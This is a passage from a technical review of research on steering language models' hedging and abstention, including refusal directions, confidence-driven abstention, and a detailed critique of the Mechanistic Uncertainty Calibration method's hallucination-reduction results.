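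Steering the early layers often produced broken text. In the middle layers, adding a direction made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about invented names, where abstaining was appropriate. For example, when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model confidently gave a wrong answer, 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. Adding random vectors had no clear effect.

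The same steering also made the model abstain more often on the answerable questions in the pairs, so a separate mechanism has to determine when to apply an abstention direction. The judge recorded only whether the model abstained, so the experiment doesn't show how often the steered model hedged before refusing.

Abstaining because a question is ambiguous and abstaining because knowledge is missing were related but not identical. At the layers where steering worked best, the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.16, which is small but far higher than random vectors would have. Steering along the ambiguity direction also changed how often the model abstained on questions about invented names.

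When a model declines to answer because it lacks knowledge, one likely cause is an internal signal for whether it recognises a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to known and unknown entities. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Increasing the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and, in one example, led the model to make up an answer. This strengthens the concern that the hedging direction may partly encode how obscure an entity is.

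### A shared step towards refusal

Models also decline requests on safety grounds, and comparing these refusals with "I don't know" answers helps show how specific the mechanism behind "I don't know" is. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts on a shared topic. Each set has a question the model can't answer, often because it concerns something fictional, and a request it should refuse for safety or privacy reasons. The other two prompts are close variants of these that it should answer. They studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal.

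For each kind, they took the difference in means between the prompts that the model should refuse and their answerable variants. The two resulting directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best, between a quarter and halfway through the model. To express the overlap another way, Son and colleagues split each direction into a part along the line halfway between them and a part at right angles to it. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the lengths of these parts are

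shared part = √((1 + c)/2)

specific part = √((1 − c)/2)

A cosine of 0.75 gives a shared part of 0.94 and an unshared part of 0.35. The 0.94 makes the overlap look more complete than it is, because two vectors at right angles would still score 0.71 on this measure. The cosines are easier to interpret, and they show a large common component.

Itai and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.19 between their missing-knowledge and safety directions. Differences in study design could explain much of the gap between this and Son and colleagues' higher figure. Son and colleagues kept only sets of four prompts in which all six models refused the two they should refuse and answered the other two, so their directions include whatever accompanies an actual refusal. Itai and colleagues chose their pairs by what the questions ask, whether or not the model declined to answer. Some of Son and colleagues'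 prompts also blur the distinction between missing knowledge and safety. A request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist is unanswerable, but a model might also refuse it for privacy reasons. Their higher figure therefore probably overstates the overlap for trivia questions.

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", in which a shared component first commits the model to refusing and the last layers then add the reason. They tested the overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals with probes that distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Probes trained on safety refusals were right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Knowledge refusals therefore seem to use both the general refusal signal and something specific to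 them.

When translated into vocabulary for the further-trained Llama, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words about law and privacy. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found distinct directions with a shared core across 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of underspecified requests and of requests beyond a model's capabilities.

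Neither study covers hedged answers, but the vocabulary suggests how steering a model to hedge could also make it refuse. A hedging vector that contains the shared component would make "certainly" less likely, as intended, but would also make "sorry" more likely. When Son and colleagues added either direction to prompts that the models had answered, refusals generally rose, most in the further-trained Llama and least in the further-trained Gemma.

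### Does low confidence cause abstention?

Hedging and abstention could also overlap because both depend on the same estimate of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the link between confidence and abstention on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured the probability a model gave to its chosen option and rescaled these probabilities to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

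GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly without the fifth option. With it, the model answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Abstention therefore removed about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 34 right ones. That is a large loss, even though some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses and the prompt encouraged caution.

The model's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic or wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and abstained gradually less often as confidence rose. The fitted curve implies that it would abstain about 80% of the time at 50% confidence and about 30% at 95%.

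To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They built a vector from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was slight. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector doesn't simply contrast right answers with wrong ones. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of a separate set of 500 questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

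The extra abstentions were poorly targeted. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it still answered under the strongest low-confidence push, compared with 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence push. Given the abstention rates, moving from the high-confidence extreme to the low-confidence one removed about 29 wrong answers and 30 right ones per 100 questions when every question was steered by the same amount.

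The steering results are good evidence that a vector can control abstention, but weaker evidence that it works through confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between abstention and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. The 67% partly follows from the experiment's design, because Gemma abstained whenever the fifth option, to abstain, was the most probable. Moving probability away from that option is therefore almost the same as abstaining less. The vector may also act partly on abstention itself, because the questions used to derive it differed in the probability of abstaining as well as in confidence in the answer.

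In a separate step more relevant to hedging, the researchers showed each of four models its own answer and had it choose a phrase for its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the rescaled probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, and correlated only moderately with them (about 0.3 to 0.4). Yet in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities. This suggests that a model's stated confidence contains some information about whether it will abstain that the answer probabilities miss. However, this is a correlation, and choosing a rating on request isn't the same as hedging in an answer with a word like "maybe".

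Confidence alone doesn't determine whether a model answers or abstains. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated level of confidence, it abstained more often as that level was raised, and the confidence measured beforehand strongly predicted abstention at every level. The four models also abstained at very different rates with the original prompt, from 27% to 82%. A fifth, Llama-3.1-70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Hedging and abstention could share a confidence signal but have different cut-offs, as in the example with 0.8 and 0.4. In that case, changing the instructions might move the cut-off for abstention without moving the one for hedging, but lowering the shared signal would affect both.

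### One direction or several?

The overlap between kinds of abstention raises the question of whether a single direction mediates verbal uncertainty, as Ji and colleagues claim. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) divide uncertainty by its cause into ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and a general category for other doubt. They take published lists of words that express doubt or certainty and estimate which change in a middle layer's activations would make the model more likely to produce each word later. For each category, they average these changes over the doubt words and subtract the average over the certainty words. Adding the resulting directions to a model's activations made it hesitate even on simple questions.

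These four directions are at right angles only because Braun and colleagues adjust them to be. Their comparison of matched prompts in Qwen3.5-27B, with 12 pairs per category, is a better test of whether the model itself separates the categories. In one pair, a bill includes a handling charge that was £85 in one prompt and was never recorded in the other. The directions from these pairs for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and missing information had cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 with each other, so steering the activations one unit along one of them also moves them 0.51 to 0.65 of a unit along each of the others.

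The directions also pointed to different words: the ambiguity direction to "ambiguous", the conflicting evidence direction to "controversial", the general uncertainty direction to "dubious" and "questionable", and the missing information direction to "cannot", "unable to" and "impossible". This hints that doubt from missing information is closer to refusal than other kinds of doubt are. In these prompts, though, the missing information was a number left out of a problem, not a fact the model had failed to learn.

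Nikas, Subramani and Mueller divide ambiguity further in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, building separate vectors for ambiguity in word meaning, in grammar, in the scope of words such as "every", and in what a speaker intends. Steering with these vectors had a weak effect on models' judgements of whether a sentence was ambiguous, though the effect was larger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. Steering could also create unwarranted doubt. With the grammar vector added, a model described a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year as slightly ambiguous, because several people have held the title. Because the researchers sorted the sentences by type before computing the vectors, the four vectors don't show that a model represents four kinds of ambiguity separately. The researchers also note that they did not compare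 ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty.

These findings mostly describe different things. Braun and colleagues and Nikas and colleagues look for the reasons a model might be unsure, while Ji and colleagues look for how unsure its answer sounds. A model can express the same doubt for different reasons. The number of directions also depends on the method, because a difference in means gives one vector for each pair of groups. Ji and colleagues compared one pair and got one vector per layer, and Braun and colleagues compared four pairs and got four, so neither result shows how many directions the model uses. The findings would conflict only if Ji and colleagues' claim meant that all expressed doubt depends on one direction and nothing else. The directions in *U-Space* are evidence against that stronger claim, but they are compatible with a single vector that raises or lowers hedging on factual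 questions.

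## How does the method decide when and how much to hedge?

Adding the same amount of the hedging direction to every answer would make right answers more doubtful along with wrong ones. If a fixed α raises verbal uncertainty by 0.3 on every question, a confident wrong answer and a confident right one both go from 0.1 to 0.4, and the reader still can't tell which to check. Steering towards abstention has the same problem. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma by the same amount on every question, it lost about as many right answers as wrong ones.

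Ji and colleagues therefore set α separately for each question, using the gap between semantic and verbal uncertainty. A large gap means the model's answers vary more than its wording suggests. They call the method Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration (MUC). Here "calibration" means matching the wording to the model's own uncertainty, which is closer to what this field usually calls faithfulness.

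### The algorithm

MUC handles each question in four steps:

1. Estimate the semantic uncertainty (SU) and the verbal uncertainty (VU), both on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Use both numbers to estimate the risk that the model will hallucinate. If the risk is low, leave the answer alone.
3. If the risk is high, subtract VU from SU to get α, and keep α between 0 and a fixed cap.
4. Generate the answer with α times the hedging direction added to the activations of every token, at each of the chosen layers.

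Ji and colleagues write the third step as

α = clip(SU − VU, 0, cap)

where "clip" turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above the cap into the cap. All the chosen layers share the same α.

In the example where ten answers named four different cities, the normalised semantic entropy was 0.56. If the judge gives the wording an average verbal uncertainty of 0.10, the gap is 0.46. Llama-3.1-8B has a cap of 1.0, so α is 0.46. Mistral's cap of 0.4 reduces α to 0.4.

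The table applies the formula to this example and to three questions from Ji and colleagues. It uses Llama's cap and assumes that the second step flags each one. The entropies of those three questions are real, but the verbal uncertainties are made up to fit the wording.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | SU | VU | SU − VU | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the 29th largest city in England? | Four different cities | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
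| Which horse won the 2013 Grand National? | The right horse, with varying details | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| What is a third divided by a half? | "6" every time | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding? | No information, every time | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows why α needs a lower limit. Without one, α would be −1, and steering would push a model that correctly indicates it lacks the answer towards asserting an answer anyway. But the limit also means that MUC can only add hedging, so a "maybe" stays even when the model gets the fact right every time.

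The third row shows a wrong answer that MUC can't catch. A third divided by a half is two-thirds, but the model gives the same wrong answer each time, so there is no gap to act on. Entropy can also miss an error when the samples are right. Ji and colleagues describe a question about the dye mauveine, which a chemist discovered while trying to make quinine. All ten samples said "quinine", but the model's main answer, generated at a lower temperature, was "quinoline". The entropy was 0, so MUC would not have hedged that answer.

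The Grand National row shows the opposite mistake. The sampled answers that Ji and colleagues print all name the winner, Auroras Encore, but they differ on the jockey and the time, and only one mentions a winning margin. The method counts these as differences in meaning, so the entropy is high even though the model can name the winner. MUC's steering then replaced the right answer with a refusal, which wrongly gave the model's lack of access to real-time data as the reason.

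### Is the gap the right size for α?

The formula sets α, the size of the push on the activations, to the difference between two uncertainty scores. MUC uses this difference to identify which answers need a larger push, but how much verbal uncertainty a push adds depends on the model. An α of 0.46 won't necessarily raise verbal uncertainty by 0.46. In the Manhattan example, an α of 0.14 and one of 0.70 produced nearly the same hedge.

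Miao and Ungar, who steer numerical confidence, also conclude that a single α cannot calibrate every question. They measure the model's response to α directly by trying every value from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on a set of validation questions and recording the average stated confidence at each. They then fit a smooth curve through these points and use it to find the α that produces the confidence they want. For instance, if the average confidence were 60% at an α of −0.5 and 56% at −0.6, a question with a target of 58% would get an α of about −0.55. Because α can be negative or positive, their method can correct both underconfidence and overconfidence.

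However, their curve describes the average question, so two questions with the same target get the same α, even if the model would have stated 95% confidence on one and 60% on the other. Ji and colleagues' formula accounts for the starting point by subtracting each question's verbal uncertainty, but it doesn't use a measured response curve. A method could combine the two by measuring how much a given α changes verbal uncertainty from different starting points.

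The caps make up for some of the differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B has large activations and needs a larger α, so its cap is 3.0. Ji and colleagues also steer Llama-3.1-70B, the model they use as a judge, with a cap of 4.0. But SU is at most 1 and VU is at least 0, so the gap between them is never more than 1. The printed formula therefore can't produce an α near these caps, and they would have no effect.

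In practice, though, raising the cap above 1 does have an effect. Ji and colleagues ran Qwen on TriviaQA with caps of 1, 3 and 5, which should have given identical results, but confident hallucinations fell from 27.3% of questions to 23.4% and then 18.6%. The 23.4% also appears in their main results for Qwen, so the main experiments involve the same discrepancy.

The paper does not explain it. One possibility is that they forgot to divide the entropy by ln 10 in practice. The gap could then reach 2.30, which would explain a difference between caps of 1 and 3, but not between 3 and 5. A more likely explanation is that they multiply the gap by the cap:

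α = cap × max(0, SU − VU)

For Llama-3.1-8B, multiplying the gap by the cap gives the same α as the printed formula because the cap is 1. The other three models would get considerably different values. With a gap of 0.46, α would be 1.38 in Qwen and 1.84 in Llama-3.1-70B, instead of 0.46 in both, and 0.18 in Mistral instead of 0.4. The printed formula also gives the same α for all gaps above 0.4 in Mistral, so a moderately overconfident answer is steered as strongly as an extremely overconfident one. Multiplying by the cap would keep the steering proportional to the gap. Anyone reproducing the results for these three models has to guess which rule to use.

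### Detecting likely hallucinations

For the second step, Ji and colleagues use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two uncertainties into a probability:

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁·SU + w₂·VU))

Training sets b, w₁ and w₂ to the values that best fit a set of questions with known outcomes. Wrong answers count as hallucinations, while right answers and refusals do not.

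Ji and colleagues test whether using both uncertainties helps by comparing the AUROC of each one alone with the AUROC of the two combined. AUROC here measures how well the detector ranks hallucinations above all other responses, including refusals.

| | Semantic only | Verbal only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
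| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| **NQ-Open** | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| **PopQA** | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

The combination beats semantic uncertainty alone in all nine cases, which supports Ji and colleagues' claim that the mismatch predicts hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty does. But in five of the nine, verbal uncertainty alone also beats semantic uncertainty. The combination improves on the better single signal by only 0.018 on average and by at most 0.045, for Llama on PopQA. For Qwen on PopQA, it does slightly worse than verbal uncertainty alone.

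Each test set has 1,000 questions, so a single AUROC in this table has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Differences between signals are more precise because all are tested on the same questions, but a gain of 0.005, as for Llama on TriviaQA, could easily be noise. The consistency across models and collections is better evidence than any single row.

Even with the best of these scores, 0.797, the detector ranks about one in five pairs the wrong way round, and on NQ-Open it is closer to one in three. Some of the apparent mistakes are grading errors. One question asks what "fission" means, but its accepted answers are titles such as "Split (album)", so a correct definition counts as a hallucination. On another question, the judge rejected "America" as the name of the yacht that the America's Cup is named after. The model gave both answers consistently, and a detector that rightly treats them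 as low-risk loses points.

Ji and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of questions that the detector classifies correctly. For Llama with both signals, it is 80.8% on TriviaQA, 70.3% on NQ-Open and 81.1% on PopQA. This may be no better than never flagging anything. In a breakdown of Llama's responses, 20.3%, 28.3% and 17.2% were hallucinations on the three datasets, respectively. If the detection test had the same mix, a detector that never flagged an answer would be right 79.7%, 71.7% and 82.8% of the time. The steering experiments have higher hallucination rates, and with those rates the detector would compare better with this baseline. Ji and colleagues don't say which rates apply to the detection test, or how high the estimated risk must be before MUC steers an answer.

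### Why doubt can mean more risk or less

On TriviaQA, models rarely refuse to answer, so doubtful wording mostly accompanies wrong answers. But Llama and Qwen each refused to answer about two in five PopQA questions. A refusal scores as maximum doubt but isn't a hallucination, so doubtful wording on PopQA often means the model has already avoided an error.

In a side experiment on Llama, Ji and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether its verbal uncertainty was high or low, then tested how well this prediction alone identified hallucinations. The AUROC was 0.68 on TriviaQA but 0.36 on PopQA, which is worse than chance. If higher classifier outputs meant more uncertainty in both tests, then more predicted uncertainty went with more hallucinations on TriviaQA and fewer on PopQA.

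Logistic regression can fit either pattern, depending on the sign of w₂, but not both at once. In a mixture of questions, the risk might be low for plain assertions, high for hedged answers and low again for refusals, and a single weight can't represent that rise and fall. Ji and colleagues choose the layers for their probes separately for each collection, which suggests that they fit the detector separately too. They test whether the hedging direction transfers from TriviaQA to the other collections, but not whether the detector does. An operator whose users ask varied questions would probably need to identify refusals first, then estimate the risk for the remaining answers.

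### Reading uncertainty before the answer

Sampling ten answers to decide how to word one takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed training linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether the semantic entropy would be high. Once a probe is trained, it can make this prediction without further sampling. They reasoned that entropy should be easier to read from activations than truthfulness, because entropy is a property of the model, while truth depends on the outside world. They also tested probes at the last token before the answer, which can work only if the activations contain signs of uncertainty before the model has written anything.

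Ji and colleagues use two such probes, one for semantic and one for verbal uncertainty. Each predicts a number rather than a high or low category:

predicted uncertainty = w·h + b

Here h contains the activations of the question's last token at several layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For Llama, the probes use layers between 5 and 25, depending on the collection and the type of uncertainty. The two predictions then replace the sampled values in the logistic regression.

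Using probes worsens detection for Llama slightly on PopQA and much more on the other two collections. The table compares both versions with a semantic entropy probe alone and with EigenScore, which Ji and colleagues substitute for semantic entropy. EigenScore measures how widely the internal representations of several sampled answers spread out.

| AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
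|---|---|---|---|
| Both uncertainties, from sampled answers | 0.797 | 0.660 | 0.757 |
| Both uncertainties, from probes | 0.735 | 0.572 | 0.748 |
| Semantic entropy probe alone | 0.669 | 0.541 | 0.702 |
| EigenScore | 0.648 | 0.563 | 0.593 |

The paper emphasises that accuracy is similar with probes and with sampling. The difference is at most 1 percentage point, but accuracy may barely distinguish this detector from one that never flags anything. On TriviaQA, AUROC is clearly lower with probes. On NQ-Open, the probe-based detector is not far above chance, so MUC would often choose the wrong answers to steer. The method also removes fewer confident hallucinations with probes in all three datasets.

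Probing after the model has answered recovers some of the loss. When Ji and colleagues moved their semantic entropy probe from the question's last token to the answer's last token, AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.740 on TriviaQA and from 0.541 to 0.613 on NQ-Open, but stayed at about 0.70 on PopQA. This makes sense if writing the answer brings out uncertainty that the question alone does not. A model may recognise a topic but still be unsure which of two names is right. The drawback is that the model has to write any flagged answer a second time.

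Even a probe on the question gives α too late to steer the question's tokens at every steered layer in a single pass. In Llama, steering starts at layer 15, but the probes for semantic uncertainty read up to layer 20 or 25, so the tokens have already passed through the first steered layers by the time α is available. An operator can steer only the answer's tokens, or have the model read the question again with steering on. Rereading a short factual question takes little compute.

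### Computing cost

With sampling, the model writes one main answer and ten more at a high temperature before MUC can decide whether and how much to hedge. Grouping the ten by meaning requires checking each of the 45 pairs in both directions, which takes up to 90 calls to another model. Twenty answers would take up to 380. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of calls grows with the square of the number of answers.

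Measuring verbal uncertainty requires more computation. The judge has 70 billion parameters, against 8 billion for the smaller Llama, so each token it reads takes nearly nine times as much computation. Ji and colleagues measure verbal uncertainty with a prompt that asks the model to hedge. If their samples for semantic entropy come from their plain prompt, the model has to answer each question several more times just for the judge. The model then generates every flagged answer again, with steering.

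*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* presents a Bayesian estimator that detects hallucinations equally well with 41% fewer sampled answers on average. It combines the samples with prior assumptions about how answers are distributed. That reduction would cut ten answers to about six, and the pairs to compare from 45 to 15. It wouldn't reduce the computation needed to judge verbal uncertainty.

Probes avoid nearly all of this extra computation and delay. A probe that reads sixteen full layers of Llama-3.1-8B multiplies about 66,000 activations by its weights, while the model does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token. Steering also takes little computation, adding 4,096 numbers at each of 17 layers, and its vectors take up about 140 kilobytes. The user would not notice the extra delay. Sampling keeps the user waiting even if the model writes all ten answers in parallel, because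 the answers must then be compared and judged.

With probes, the sampling happens during training instead of when users ask questions. Ji and colleagues draw 10,000 training questions from each collection, and a probe needs an uncertainty value for each one. Labelling them takes 100,000 sampled answers per collection for semantic entropy alone, plus the comparisons and the judging. This is the same work as running the sampling version on 10,000 users' questions, so a busy service would soon save more computation than the labelling used. However, the operator has to repeat the training for each new model. Ji and colleagues also warn that relying on trained probes may limit how well the method adapts to unfamiliar kinds of question. Sampling may still be the better choice for a service with few users, or one where a missed error would have serious consequences.

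## How far do wrong answers fall, and what replaces them?

Ji and colleagues report that MUC cut confident hallucinations by an average of 29.6% across four models when it measured uncertainty from sampled answers. Some of that reduction came from answers that stayed wrong but gained a hedge. In the same results, wrong answers overall, hedged or not, fell by about 16%.

The table shows each model's results before and after MUC, as percentages of questions averaged over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. The "before" figures are the same in the first two columns because Ji's team treats every wrong answer before steering as confident.

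| | Confident hallucinations | All hallucinations | Correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

In relative terms, confident hallucinations fell by 31% in Llama-3.1-8B, 38% in Mistral, 28% in Qwen and 21% in Llama-3.1-70B. Wrong answers overall fell by 21%, 24%, 10% and 9%, respectively. MUC hedged some wrong answers and replaced others with abstentions. It didn't correct them, since correct answers also fell slightly in every model.

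The 70B model improved least. Its wording already matched its semantic uncertainty better than the smaller models' did, which would leave MUC smaller gaps to correct. But one large model is weak evidence about the effect of size, and the results vary widely by dataset. On PopQA, the 70B model's confident hallucinations fell by 32%, compared with 36% for the 8B model. On NQ-Open, they fell by only 10%, compared with 35% for the 8B model.

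### One thousand questions

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open show what these percentages mean for a user. The test has 1,000 questions.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, not hedged | 402 | 262 | −140 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | 65 | +65 |
| Correct | 507 | 477 | −30 |
| Abstained | 91 | 196 | +105 |

Steering reduced the number of questions the model answered from 909 to 804 and raised the share of those answers that were right from 55.8% to 59.3%. A reader who ignores hedges gains only those 3.5 percentage points. Trusting only the unhedged answers gives higher accuracy, but Ji and colleagues don't report how many of the 477 correct answers were hedged, so the size of the gain is unclear. If none of them were hedged, 477 of 739 unhedged answers would be right, or 65%. Any hedged correct answers would lower that figure.

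These are net changes, because the model writes each flagged answer again with steering on, which can make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. The net loss of 30 correct answers could mean that 30 became abstentions, or that 40 were lost and 10 wrong answers became right. Finding out which happened would require tracking individual questions, but the published results include only totals.

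Even so, the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers much more often than random abstentions would have. If the model had declined 105 of its 909 answers at random, it would have lost about 59 right answers and 46 wrong ones. With MUC, the net loss was 30 right answers and 75 wrong ones.

A harder test is to compare MUC with a system that doesn't steer and only declines the answers most likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues (2026) warn that many claimed reductions in hallucinations come from refusing more often, which moves a model along an existing trade-off between wrong and right answers without improving it. They ask researchers to show that a method keeps more right answers than a baseline at the same error rate. Ji's team doesn't report that comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. MUC's detector has an AUROC of 0.66 on NQ-Open. If its risk scores for right and wrong answers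 follow two bell curves of equal width, declining the riskiest answers until 75 wrong ones are gone would also remove about 36 right ones. MUC lost 30, which is too close to 36 to count as an improvement, given how rough the estimate is. Unlike that system, MUC also hedges 65 of the remaining errors.

### Hedges on TriviaQA, abstentions on PopQA

What replaces a confident error depends heavily on the questions. The next table shows the net changes per 1,000 questions, averaged over the four models. The first row, the drop in confident errors, is the sum of the next two rows.

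| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in confident errors | 78 | 109 | 170 |
| Errors that are now hedged | 55 | 60 | 48 |
| Drop in all errors | 23 | 49 | 122 |
| Drop in correct answers | 6 | 17 | 22 |
| Rise in abstentions | 29 | 66 | 144 |

On TriviaQA, hedged errors account for 70% of the drop in confident errors, so MUC mostly works as its designers intended. On PopQA they account for only 28%, and most of the drop comes with a large rise in abstentions. This pattern is most extreme for Mistral, whose confident errors on PopQA fell from 58.2% of questions to 26.7% while its abstentions rose from 15.4% to 43.6%. Only 5.8% of questions got a hedged wrong answer.

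The averages also depend heavily on PopQA, which accounts for 63% of the total drop in wrong answers. Mistral's PopQA results alone account for a third of the total drop. Without PopQA, the average reduction would be 24% for confident hallucinations and 10% for all wrong answers.

This pattern fits the idea that hedging and abstention share a confidence signal, since a model may start closer to abstaining on PopQA's obscure subjects. It would also appear if the hedging direction pushed mostly towards declining, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an operator who wants hedged answers rather than refusals can expect MUC to do worse on questions about little-known people and works.

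### Were all the original errors unhedged?

The 29.6% depends on the assumption that every wrong answer was confident before steering. Ji and colleagues justify this by saying that the original models rarely expressed doubt without refusing to answer. After steering, they count a wrong answer as confident only if its verbal uncertainty is below a cut-off, which they set from the data but don't report. Confident errors are therefore counted differently in the two columns, which favours the method if any of the original errors were hedged.

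Some of the published averages suggest that they were. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the average verbal uncertainty of incorrect responses was 0.50 before steering. Refusals could account for part of this, if they count as incorrect responses with an uncertainty of 1. Wrong answers made up 23.3% of responses and refusals 5.4%, so the wrong answers alone would then average

(0.50 × 28.7 − 5.4) / 23.3 ≈ 0.38

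That is close to the score for "I'm not really sure about this, but I think", so it seems unlikely that all of these answers are confident.

The uncertainty scores may come from the prompt that asks for hedging and the error rates from the plain prompt. In that case, the original answers could have been as unhedged as the assumption requires. It is unclear from the paper which prompt produced the scores. If they describe the original answers, the true starting rate of confident hallucinations was below 23.3%, and the reduction was smaller than reported.

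The count of all wrong answers doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same rule before and after steering and needs no cut-off. The 16% is therefore the more reliable of the two figures, though it doesn't account for the hedges that MUC is designed to add.

### How much comes from the hedging direction?

The random-vector test gives another reason to treat the starting rate with caution. On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three quarters of the hedging direction's reduction without making Llama's incorrect responses sound any more doubtful. A change in the counting rule would produce this result, because some errors that were always hedged would stop counting as "confident" once the cut-off applied to them, whatever vector the researchers added. Random vectors might also have changed some answers, but readers can't check this because Ji and colleagues don't report overall error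 or abstention rates for that test.

A reduction that random vectors also produce isn't evidence for the hedging direction. Across the three collections, Llama's confident hallucinations averaged 32.4% without steering, 28.0% with random vectors and 22.3% with the hedging direction, so random vectors account for about 43% of the drop. The hedging direction's relative reduction is 31% compared with no steering, but 21% compared with random vectors. The reduction compared with random vectors is 5% on TriviaQA, 26% on NQ-Open and 25% on PopQA.

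Nobody has published the same control for the other three models. If random vectors accounted for a similar share of their reductions, the four-model average would be closer to 20% than 30%, but this is a guess based on one model.

Results on transfer are more favourable. The direction built only from TriviaQA did almost as well on the other two collections, so an operator could probably build it from one set of trivia questions and apply it to other short factual questions.

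### Results with probes

MUC does much less when probes estimate its two uncertainties from the question alone. Ji and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Confident hallucinations, % of questions | No steering | Sampled uncertainties | Probe-predicted uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 19.0 | 22.3 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 21.6 | 29.7 |
| Average | 32.4 | 22.3 | 26.8 |

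With probes instead of sampling, the average drop shrinks from 10.1 points to 5.6. Ji's team calls the two versions comparable, which holds for NQ-Open but not for the other datasets. On TriviaQA, the probe version removed 10 confident errors per 1,000 questions, while the sampling version removed 43. On both TriviaQA and PopQA, the probe version left more confident hallucinations than random vectors did in the sampling version. The two versions also steered different answers, so the comparison isn't clean, but it does show how much of the benefit depends on estimating the uncertainties well.

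With probes, MUC kept the largest share of its reduction on NQ-Open (over four-fifths), even though the probes detect hallucinations worst there (AUROC 0.57). On PopQA, the AUROC is 0.75, almost the same as with sampling, yet MUC lost two-thirds of its reduction. One likely reason is that the probes also set α. If they predict too small a gap between the uncertainties, MUC steers risky answers too little, even when the detector ranks them correctly. The verbal uncertainty scores on PopQA fit this explanation. With sampling, incorrect answers averaged 0.73 after steering. With probes, steering added doubt to correct answers, raising their average from 0.17 to 0.39, but incorrect answers averaged 0.59, slightly below the unsteered 0.61.

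Probes reduce the compute MUC needs, which matters in a live service, but the 29.6% cut comes from the version that uses sampling. With probes, the cut for Llama was 17%. Ji's team reports no results with probes for the other models, and no abstention or correctness rates with probes for any model.

### Does a hedged error count as a hallucination?

MUC's main result is either 30% or 16%, depending on what counts as a hallucination, and researchers disagree about that. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. The word meant any factual error in 36 papers, a confident or plausible factual error in 32, and text that contradicts a source document or itself in the other 23.

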